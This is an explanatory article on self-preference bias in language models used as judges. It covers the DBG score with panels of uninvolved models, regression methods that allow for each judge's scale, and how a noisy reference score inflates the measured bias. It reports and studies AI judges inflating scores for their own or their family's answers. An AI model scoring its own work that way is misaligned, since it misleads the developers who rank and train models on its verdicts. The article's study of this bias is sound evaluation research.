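# Labels from Uninvolved Models as a Standard of Response Quality: How They Work and Where They Fail

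## Why a judge's verdict mixes quality with bias

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Developers also use them to grade text, including text written by other language models, and researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge is the model that grades, a candidate answer is a text it grades, and the author of an answer is the model that wrote it. One model can be both judge and author. For example, a developer who wants to rank ten models may well pick the strongest of them as judge, and that model then grades its own answers along with the others. If it ranks first, it may have written the best answers or it may favor its own, and the developer can't tell which from the ranking alone. One remedy is to have models that wrote none of the answers grade them too. How far to trust their grades depends on what exactly is wrong with the first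 judge's grades.

### How models judge

Models are used to judge responses to open-ended requests because a program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, and human readers are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested the leading models of the time as substitutes for human judges. They used MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for instance out of ten.

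Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge changes. Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the judge a worked solution to grade against. On ten maths questions, with the two answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model) judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials without the solution and in 3 of 20 with it. GPT-4 had written the solutions itself, so a judge's output was already serving as the standard in this early work.

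Researchers usually summarize pairwise verdicts as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's answers win. But the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. Researchers therefore commonly run each comparison in both orders, then either average the results or count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

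Leaderboards are the most visible use of model judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes an early automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now divides the judging among panels of three models. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google decides each head-to-head comparison in its test of office work. The firm also ranks models from those three companies.

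Judges are also used to train models and build datasets, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). In reward modelling, for example, one model's scores determine which outputs another model learns to produce. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, worry that a reward model that gives higher scores to models like itself will supervise them less strictly, and that the bias can grow if a model trains on its own feedback.

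Although a judge's verdict also reflects bias, it carries information about quality. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-bench comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better* that, on questions with known right answers, rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy.

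### The early evidence

A judge shows self-preference when it favors its own answers more than their quality warrants. Other names for this are self-bias, self-enhancement bias and narcissism. Family preference is the same bias toward answers from models in the judge's own family, such as Meta's Llama series.

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing the win rates that model judges and people gave each model. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues wrote that they "cannot determine" whether the models had the bias. They added that a controlled test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

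A year later Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections and gathered summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90%, and a model's preference for its own summaries rose almost linearly with its ability to recognise them. The researchers considered this initial evidence for their explanation, but acknowledged that they had not controlled for the quality of the summaries and that a preference for one's own work is justified when the work is better.

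Later tests cast doubt on the idea that models recognize their own writing. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5, a text and a list of its ten possible authors. The models named the right one 10 to 11% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Quality can also affect the results of recognition tests. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to pick out their own answer picked the one they rated best. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* offers an explanation that doesn't require recognition. Judges give higher marks than people do to text the judges find easy to predict (text of low "perplexity"), whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is easier for it to predict.

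A model's judgments do seem to depend on what it is told about authorship. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models rate sets of ready-made story ingredients, which leave no room for a personal writing style. Labeling a set as the judge's own selection raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with labeling it as another model's, and the true source made no difference. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), three of four models switched their preference to a rival when a prompt told them they were that rival.

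The original effect also now looks smaller. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reproduced four earlier studies, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, which leads to wrong verdicts whether or not the judge wrote the answer.

### One number, two unknowns

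Much of this confusion has a simple root, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put into a formula. Suppose that the score judge A gives to an answer r is roughly

score = true quality + bias, or S_A(r) ≈ Q(r) + b_A(r).

If model A compares its own answer with model B's and is biased only towards its own, it picks its own with probability σ(δ + b_A). δ is the quality of A's answer minus the quality of B's, b_A is A's bias, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. Because the probability depends only on the sum of δ and b_A, collecting more verdicts from the same judge gives a more precise estimate of that sum but can't separate the quality gap from the bias.

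In this formula, bias is anything other than quality that affects the score, including factors unrelated to authorship. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that the answers already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. A judge that scores long answers higher and also writes long answers will favour its own, even if it can't tell which answers it wrote.

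In a hypothetical example, models S and W answer the same questions, and each then judges every pair of answers. S writes the better answer 70% of the time and judges without bias, so it gives itself a win rate of 70%. W writes the better answer only 30% of the time, but it is so biased toward its own answers that it also gives itself 70%. The verdicts alone show only that each model preferred its own answers 70% of the time, and at least three explanations are consistent with that result.

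| True win rate of S | Excess that S gives itself | Excess that W gives itself |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 40 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 30% | 40 points | none |

Two unbiased judges would award themselves shares that add up to 100%. These add up to 140%, so at least one of the judges is biased. Panickssery and colleagues used this check as indirect evidence that the preference they had found went beyond quality. In the formula, the two shares for any one question add up to more than 100% exactly when the two biases add up to more than zero. The check works because the quality gap cancels out, but it reflects only the total bias. Working out how much of it belongs to each judge requires some outside knowledge of how good the answers are.

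Real data behave in the same way. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while its opponent, Llama-3.1-70B, gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. On those two figures Qwen looks slightly partial to itself. A panel of three outside models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had if anything been too modest. (The difference between a judge's figure and the panel's is what Chen and colleagues call the DBG score.)

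Newer models also appear at first to favor their own selections. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels from their story ingredients, seven of the ten judges still gave their own selections higher average marks. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, giving its own selections an average of 4.88 points and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied. The average gap fell to 0.003 points.

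Differences in answer quality can also hide a judge's bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) simulated a judge with a fixed self-preference and varied only the quality of its answers. When its answers were worse than the others, the bias partly offset their lower quality, and the judge's scores looked fair. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in practice with four model families. The obvious measure of bias, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the rest, had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' quality. Qwen, the strongest family, looked heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, looked neutral, but a corrected comparison found family preference in both.

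### Where outside knowledge can come from

A reference label is a verdict on an answer's quality that researchers compare with the judge's verdict. It becomes a gold standard once they treat it as true. Reference labels can come from four obvious sources, each with a drawback.

- People are costly and often disagree: three trained raters per answer in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues reached an average of only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time.
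- Answer keys and software tests cover only questions with checkable answers, which leaves out most of the open-ended work that made people turn to model judges.
- Models outside the contest are cheap and can grade anything, but they may share the judge's tastes and mistakes.
- The judged models themselves are the most convenient source, and they bring into the reference the very bias that it should expose.

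Chen and colleagues chose models outside the comparison, and *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes their method as taking gold labels from "uninvolved models". A model can be involved with an answer to different degrees, so a panel that counts as uninvolved by a lax test may not by a stricter one.

At a minimum, no panel member should have written the answers. Artificial Analysis does not meet this condition, because its judges' developers compete in the ranking. The firm samples among three judges to reduce the bias, but this does not remove it. If a judge gave its own model family 20 extra points and decided a third of the comparisons, that family would still gain almost 7 points, while a developer with no judge on the panel would gain nothing. A model that rewrites an answer is also partly its author. Chen and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3 off the panel for an experiment in which it rewrote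 answers in a new style.

A stricter condition excludes judges from the same model family as the model that wrote the answer. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, judges assigned roughly twice the probability to words in their own family's answers as to words in other families' answers. If judges do favor predictable text, a judge from the same family as the answer's author will favor the answer for much the same reason the author would. Researchers must choose how broadly to define a family. For example, the panel used by Chen and colleagues included Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of the models they tested was Gemma 2, which also comes from Google.

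Models from different companies can still be linked through training data, because developers often train one model on text that another has written. This can lead a judge to favour a related model, which researchers call preference leakage. Chen and colleagues chose their panel with this risk in mind, but its three members included DeepSeek-V3, and one of the models they tested was a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own R1 model.

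The hardest condition to meet is that panel members should not make the same mistakes as the judge or each other. Two models with no author, developer or training text in common may still make the same confident error, in which case their agreement counts one opinion twice. Awuni and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues, who found that judges favour models that behave like them, and Kohli, who found that shared errors make a panel less diverse than its membership suggests. Detecting shared errors requires testing the models on questions with known answers, because they can't be identified from a list of developers.

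## Taking quality labels from a panel of uninvolved models

In 2024, *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed using a panel of several smaller models from different families as the judge instead of one large model. It found that the panel judged better, showed less bias toward its members' own answers and cost less than a seventh as much. Chen and colleagues later used a panel to supply reference labels for testing another model's judgments.

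### How the method works

Each test starts with two models answering the same requests. Chen and colleagues drew 500 items at random from each of three datasets: AlpacaEval (general requests to an assistant), TruthfulQA (questions that can lead a model to repeat popular falsehoods) and WMT19 (German texts to translate into English). For the first two datasets, they asked the models for answers of at most 200 words, to limit the effect of the judges' bias toward longer answers.

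One of the two models then judges each pair of answers. It is shown the request and both answers, and told to name the better one with a single letter. The researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each letter, swap the order of the answers, record the probabilities again, and average the two probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average is counted as the better one. The other model judges the same pairs in the same way.

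Three models that wrote none of the answers then vote on each pair: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Probabilities aren't available for some of them, so each choice counts as a full vote and the majority decides. The DBG score, short for the "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge", is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

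In the earlier example of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 (52.3% minus the panel's 54.5%), so it no longer appears to favor itself. Llama gave itself 50.0% and the panel gave it 45.5%, so its score is +4.5.

The panel's labels affect how the total of 2.3 is split between the two scores, but not the total itself. If the panel overrated Qwen's answers by 3 points, the correct scores would be +0.8 for Qwen and +1.5 for Llama, and both models would slightly favor their own answers.

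### Deriving the score

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning strengths into chances of winning, for instance in a sports tournament. If judge A gives the two answers the scores S_A(r_A) and S_A(r_B), it prefers its own with probability

P(r_A beats r_B) = σ(S_A(r_A) − S_A(r_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function from the previous section, also called the sigmoid because its graph is S-shaped. A difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. As before, the difference is roughly δ + b_A, the quality gap plus the judge's bias, and an unbiased judge would see only δ. Averaging over all requests (written E) and subtracting gives

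DBG = E[σ(δ + b_A)] − E[σ(δ)] ≈ E[σ′(δ) · b_A].

The approximation holds for small biases. σ′, the slope of the curve, converts bias into percentage points of win rate. If the quality gap and the bias are only weakly correlated, the score is roughly the average bias times the average slope, so Chen and colleagues treat the score as a rescaled estimate of the bias.

However, the effect of a given bias on the win rate varies between pairs of models. It is largest when the two answers are equally good and nearly zero when one is much better. A bias of 0.4 raises a judge's win rate from 50% to about 60% if the answers are equal, but only from 95.3% to 96.8% if its own answer is better by 3. Equal biases can therefore produce very different DBG scores, and a low score is weak evidence that a judge is fair if it wins nearly every comparison.

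The experiments also depart from the formula by counting each probability as a win or a loss. A judge that preferred its own answer with 55% probability on every item would have a win rate of 55% by the formula and 100% in the experiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that it is small when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. But the curve is almost flat at those extremes, so a small bias would have almost no measurable effect.

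### What the panel's own bias does

Panel members have biases too. Write b̄ for the panel's average bias toward A's answer over B's. The panel's win rate for A is then about E[σ(δ)] + E[σ′(δ) · b̄], and subtracting it from the judge's win rate leaves

measured DBG ≈ E[σ′(δ) · (b_A − b̄)].

To first order, the score measures how much more the judge favors its own answers than the panel favors them. Chen and colleagues argue that the panel's contribution to the score is negligible if each member's bias is small or if the biases fluctuate around zero. Adding members helps cancel biases that point in different directions, but not a bias that all members share.

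Suppose models A and B write equally good answers, but A uses more bulleted lists and every judge overrates lists by 0.5. A overrates its own writing by a further 0.3. A's win rate is then 69% by its own judgments and 62% by the panel's, so its DBG score is 7 points, although the correct win rate is 50%. If A's only bias were the shared one toward lists, its DBG score would be zero.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the researcher wants to know. A measure that excludes shared taste may suit a researcher asking whether a judge treats its own answers differently from the way other models treat them. But a researcher who uses the judge to rank models will still get a ranking that is wrong by 19 points, and the DBG score will account for only 7 of them.

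A biased panel can also make a fair judge look biased. If the panel undervalues A's style and A doesn't, b̄ is negative and A's score is positive. A negative score is equally ambiguous, since the judge may underrate its own answers or the panel may overrate them.

Human labels can reveal a bias that judge models share. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, measures how far a judge's preference for a related model's answers exceeds the preference in the human labels, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. Most of the resulting figures are positive. If every judge rates the same comparisons, the human labels cancel in the subtraction, leaving the judge's preference minus the control judges' preference, much like a DBG score with a panel of six. The human labels are still useful before the subtraction, because the control judges' excess over them measures the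 shared bias.

### What the scores show

The largest differences are between small and large models. Chen and colleagues paired seven Qwen2.5-Instruct models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, the smallest model had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model had a score of 2.1. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at following instructions and judging quality.

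A judge can get a high DBG score without favoring itself. If it can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random, it gives itself about 50%, which is too high if its answers usually lose. Llama-3.1-8B came close to this when compared with the 70-billion-parameter version: it gave itself 49.5%, and the panel gave it 27.9%. Roytburg and colleagues reanalyzed the released data with matched controls and traced most of the apparent self-preference to judging errors of this kind.

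Chen and colleagues also compared base models, trained only to predict text, with "Instruct" versions trained further as assistants. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version, the Instruct version gave itself 82.0% and the panel gave it 81.8%, a DBG score of 0.2. The base model gave itself 43.8%, but the panel gave it 18.2%, a score of 25.6. The researchers concluded that further training does not make self-preference worse.

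Their other results support this less clearly. In five such contests on AlpacaEval between versions of the same size, the further-trained version had the lower score in two, with Llama-3.1-8B and Google's gemma-2-9b, and the higher score in three. In both Qwen contests every score was negative. For example, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 5.7%, while the panel gave it 18.5%.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's DBG score depends heavily on the opponent and the task, as the win rates in Chen and colleagues' charts show, so the score of 0.2 doesn't describe the model in general either.

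| Opponent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.2 | −1.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1 | 15.6 | 8.9 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 12.4 | 22.6 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9.9 | 12.9 | 16.6 |

Even the contrast with the base model is absent in translation, where the base model scores 6.7 and the Instruct version 8.2. Any report of a DBG score should therefore name the opponent and the task.

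Some of the smaller scores may be due to chance. A win rate p measured on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is its typical distance from the rate that unlimited similar items would give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a set of 164 programming problems at a 50% success rate. With 500 items at the same rate, it is 2.2 points.

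A DBG score compares two win rates on the same items, so its standard error should be calculated from the item-by-item differences, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing two models. Only items on which the judge and the panel disagree affect the score. If they disagree on 20 to 30% of 500 items, a small DBG score has a standard error of 2.0 to 2.4 points and a 95% margin of 4 to 5 points either way. Scores of 25.6 and 41.7 are far outside that margin, but Qwen's −2.2 is within it, so the panel's labels remove the evidence that Qwen favored its own responses but don't show that it underrated them.

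The margin also matters for the results on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested two, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, along with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base. All three were compared with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the judges saw only final answers. The DeepSeek model had a DBG score of 4.8, the ordinary model 2.6 and QwQ 0.6. The researchers concluded that reasoning models are not necessarily less biased, and differences of this size can't support a much stronger claim.

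QwQ's score is also low partly because the panel gave it a win rate of 92.4%, where the curve is nearly flat and a given bias changes the win rate less. If the quality gap is constant across items, QwQ's 0.6 points correspond to a bias of about 0.09, and the ordinary model's 2.6 points to about 0.11. The DeepSeek model's score of 4.8 points may be too low, because DeepSeek-V3 was on the panel. If V3 favored answers from its own developer's model, the panel's win rate was too high and the true bias is larger.

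Chen and colleagues also tested three commercial models that did not disclose probabilities. They counted a tie whenever a model changed its verdict after the answers swapped places, which happened on more than 45% of items for each model. With ties excluded, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku preferred its own answers in 96.6% of cases, against 88.0% for the panel. But the panel's figure covers all the items, including those counted as ties for Claude. If each tie counts as half a win, Claude's figure falls to 75.0%, 13 points below the panel's, and the other two models also fall below the panel. Chen and colleagues wrote only that Claude "may exhibit" self-preference, and even that depends on how ties are treated.

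All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old. The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash over stronger models from the same companies to save money. The sizes of the scores are therefore weak evidence about current judges, though anyone can repeat the method with newer models.

### Rewriting the answers in one style

If judges favor their own style, putting both answers into the same style should reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers, once to be "attractive" and once to be "humorous". Because DeepSeek-V3 had partly written the answers, only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash supplied the reference labels.

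With DeepSeek-V3 on the panel, Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 21.6 against the 70-billion-parameter version. Without DeepSeek-V3, the score for the same original answers was 18.7. The judge's verdicts were identical in both cases, so the 2.9-point difference came entirely from the change in the panel.

After the attractive rewrite, the score fell to 7.2, which the researchers took as a sign that a common style reduces self-preference. But Llama-3.1-8B still split its verdicts almost evenly, giving itself a win rate of 49.8%, compared with 49.5% before. The score fell because the panel's figure rose from 30.8% to 42.6%. The rewriting seems to have made the panel judge the two models' answers as more equal, perhaps because DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker ones.

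Chen and colleagues checked whether the rewriting had preserved the content of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning before and after. The representations largely overlapped, but these answers had needed less repair than those of the 8-billion-parameter base model.

The other results are mixed. The humorous rewrite lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 8.4 to 5.9, but the attractive one raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's from 2.0 to 5.8. The attractive rewrite barely changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score, from 8.6 to 8.3. Style may well contribute to self-preference, but this experiment can't show how much, because the rewriting changed the reference along with the answers.

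Training two models on the same data had a more consistent effect. After Chen and colleagues trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one collection of conversations, the models' DBG scores against each other fell, from 10.5 to 2.1 for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. Only Llama's drop is larger than chance would readily explain.

### Checking the panel against people

The method depends on the panel being right, at least on average. To check this, Chen and colleagues had people compare the answers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 100 AlpacaEval requests, then compared their judgments with the panel's. The larger model's win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the people. The panel and the people agreed on 74% of individual items.

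The totals are much closer than the labels because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. Of the 26 items on which the panel and the people disagreed, the panel favored the larger model on about 14 or 15 and the people favored it on about 11 or 12. Only the difference of 3 affects the win rate. This cancelling helps a DBG score, which compares totals. But about a quarter of the individual labels differ from a human verdict, which matters to anyone who uses them one at a time, for example to find the items on which a judge wrongly chose its own answer.

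Agreement of 74% is also weaker than it seems, because labelers can agree by chance. Two labelers who picked the larger model 66% and 63% of the time, without looking at the answers, would agree on 54% of items. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.43 here.

But people often disagree with each other too. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two annotators compared answers from a different set of models and had an agreement score of 0.72 on 119 examples, with half a point given when only one of them called a tie. By that measure, the panel did about as well as a second person would have. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their own annotators agreed, so we can't tell how many of the 26 disagreements were the panel's mistakes.

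A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out a large panel bias. With 26 disagreements, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 5 points, and the 95% range is roughly −7 to +13. The panel could have overrated the larger model by 10 points and still produced this result, and an error of that size would exceed most of the larger judges' DBG scores.

The published version of the paper adds two more pairs, and the panel's totals are again close to people's. For Llama-3.1-70B against Qwen2.5-72B, the panel gave Llama 49.5% and people gave it 51%. In the pair from the opening example, the panel gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 57.5% and people gave it 60%. The human figure supports the view that Qwen's 52.3% for itself was not favoritism, but it comes from 100 items and has a margin of error of almost 10 points.

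Chen and colleagues also report that any two panel members agreed on 81 to 87% of items, and they count this in favor of the labels. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the same labels, found kappas of 0.60 to 0.68 between members on the released data, higher than the 0.43 between the panel and people. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Noisy human labels could explain the gap, but so could a bias that the three models share and people don't. Adding similar models to the panel would not remove such a bias. Roytburg and colleagues warn that the labels are not definitive gold standards and may contain biases unrelated to authorship.

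## Allowing for judges that use different scales

A judge's leniency affects single scores but not win rates, because a judge that raises both answers' scores by the same amount still picks the same winner. If a judge gives its own answers an average of 0.93 and people give them 0.90, the extra 0.03 may come from self-preference or from equal leniency toward all answers. Differences in leniency are easy to produce. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories, but favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

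Subtracting the amount by which the judge overrates other models' answers as well corrects for a judge that is merely lenient, but not for one that also uses a narrower part of the scale. Suppose a judge with no self-preference turns every human score S into 0.3 + 0.7 × S. If people give its answers 0.9 on average and other models' answers 0.8, the judge gives them 0.93 and 0.86. It overrates its own answers by 0.03, so plain subtraction makes it look biased toward itself. Also subtracting the 0.06 by which it overrates the others gives −0.03, which looks like a bias against itself.

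Ranks avoid the problem of judges using different scales. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses ranks because a half-point from a generous judge doesn't equal a half-point from a strict one. But ranks don't show how far apart the responses are. The alternative is to estimate how each judge uses the scale.

### A regression with a term for each judge's scale

Spiliopoulou and colleagues do this with a linear regression. For a score that judge j gives to an answer, the model is

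judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j · S + γ_j · [own answer] + λ_F · [answer from the same family] + η_d + ε.

S is the reference score, which in the main analysis comes from people. Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it fits and 0 otherwise. The other terms are defined below.

- α is a constant, and δ_j is judge j's leniency, which raises or lowers all its scores equally.
- β_j is the judge's sensitivity, or how much its score rises when the reference score rises by one.
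- γ_j is self-preference, the extra score the judge gives an answer because it wrote it.
- λ_F is family preference. It applies to answers by the judge's relatives but not to its own, so that the two biases stay separate.
- η_d allows for dimensions of quality, such as helpfulness, on which judges in general score higher or lower than people do, and ε is whatever remains.

A line fitted to the judge's scores for unrelated models relates its scale to the human one. Self-preference is the vertical distance between that line and the judge's scores for its own answers. In the researchers' illustration, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25 gives 0.40 to another model's answer with a reference score of 0.5, and 0.65 to an equally good answer of its own. For the compressed judge in the earlier example, the line predicts exactly the 0.93 that the judge gave itself, so the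 regression correctly finds no self-preference.

### What the regression found

The data consist of 5,364 answers, one from each of nine models to each of 596 prompts. The prompts asked for news summaries or answers to open-ended questions. The models were three versions of Claude and two each of GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. All nine also served as judges and, along with three trained human raters, scored the answers on six dimensions: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The average of the three human ratings was the reference score.

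These ratings are noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.28. It was 0.47 for completeness and helpfulness but only about 0.15 for conciseness, logical robustness and faithfulness. Agreement was low partly because most answers were good, which left few differences in quality to agree on. A more expert team also rated 210 of the answers. On average, 91% of the original ratings fell within the range of the experts' ratings, but the correlation between the two teams' ratings was only 0.33.

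GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings predicted. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Judges from the GPT and Claude families also favored other models in their own family, while those from the Llama and Mistral families did not.

Llama 3 8B had a negative self-preference, and the clearest source was faithfulness. People saw little difference between the models on faithfulness, but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers. The negative estimate may therefore reflect harsh scoring on one criterion more than a general tendency to underrate their own answers. Self-preference also varied by dimension in other judges. In the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was largest for logical correctness, even though taste might be expected to matter least there.

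The effects are small in absolute terms, but so are the differences between models. Most of the judges' average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the self-preference they measured, so the bias could change which model ranks first.

The regression also assumes that judges and people share any other biases. This seems to hold for length. Judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression controlled for human scores. If a judge rewarded length more than people do but wrote short answers itself, the lower scores it gave short answers could hide its self-preference.

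### Replacing people with an excluded family

Human ratings may be less accurate than the judges' ratings, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis using reference scores from models. Including a judge's own scores in the reference would have made the test circular, so they set aside each model family in turn. When they set aside Mistral, for example, they removed both Mistral models' answers from the data and stopped testing the two models as judges. They averaged the two models' scores for each remaining answer to get its reference score, then ran the regression on the other seven models.

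The results were similar. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favored themselves, Llama 3 8B had a negative estimate, and models in the GPT and Claude families favored others in their own family. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of the human raters produced the pattern.

The excluded family is in effect an uninvolved panel of two or three models from a single developer. Its models didn't write the answers, but they may share biases with the judges, such as a preference for familiar text. Agreement between the two analyses also can't rule out an error that affects both, such as random noise in the reference, which pushes the estimate in the same direction whether people or models supply the scores.

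### How a noisy reference creates self-preference

If a judge has sensitivity β and self-preference γ, and its own answers are truly better than the others by Δ, then on average it scores its own answers higher than the others by βΔ + γ.

The regression has to work out how much of that gap quality explains, and it sees quality only through a reference score that equals true quality plus random error. Call the reference's reliability ρ. This is the share of the variation in reference scores, within each of the two groups of answers, that comes from real differences in quality. When two answers differ in their reference scores, part of the difference is luck, so the judge's scores differ by less than they would with a perfect reference. The line becomes flatter, with a slope of βρ instead of β. The average gap in reference scores is still Δ, because the errors cancel over many answers. The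 regression therefore credits βρΔ to quality and the rest to self-preference:

estimated self-preference = βΔ + γ − βρΔ = γ + β(1 − ρ)Δ.

With a sensitivity of 0.8, a reliability of 0.7 and a true quality gap of 0.1, the second term is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.024. So a perfectly fair judge would appear to favor itself by more than 0.02, a difference that can affect rankings.

The reliability of the human scores was probably lower than 0.7. If alpha is read as the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for averages gives about 0.54 for the mean of three. The quality gaps were probably also smaller than 0.1, because the models' scores were so close together. A reliability of 0.54 and a gap of 0.03 would produce a false self-preference of 0.011, about half of the 0.02.

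Statisticians have known about this error in other fields for decades. Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, examined it in studies of whether children with a certain trait learn more from training. Researchers often compare children who scored the same on a test before the training. But if children with the trait tend to have higher ability, one who only matches the score of a child without it has probably had bad luck, and will tend to do better next time without having learned anything. Eriksson and Häggström simulated 1,000 experiments in which no child's ability changed. The regression showed a positive effect of the trait in more than 98% of them.

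Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error around the wrong value. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false positives were most common with large samples and moderately reliable measures, and that the rate sometimes approached 100%.

The false effect has the same sign as Δ, so strong models seem to favor themselves and weak ones seem to do the opposite. The results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly fit this pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models and had positive estimates, while Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest and had a negative one. Removing the weakest models' answers, which narrows the quality gaps, also made the estimates slightly smaller. But Mistral 7B was also weak and had no such negative estimate, and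 Llama's was largest on faithfulness, where people saw almost no quality gap and noise could therefore explain little of the estimate. Noise probably inflated some of the estimates but didn't create the whole pattern. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can have this effect.

More raters per answer would reduce the error, as would a statistical model that estimates the reference's unreliability along with the bias. Westfall and Yarkoni review statistical remedies of this kind. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also suggest using a limited number of human ratings to correct many model ratings, with separate corrections for each dimension and for answers from inside and outside the judge's family.

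### Using the judges as one another's reference

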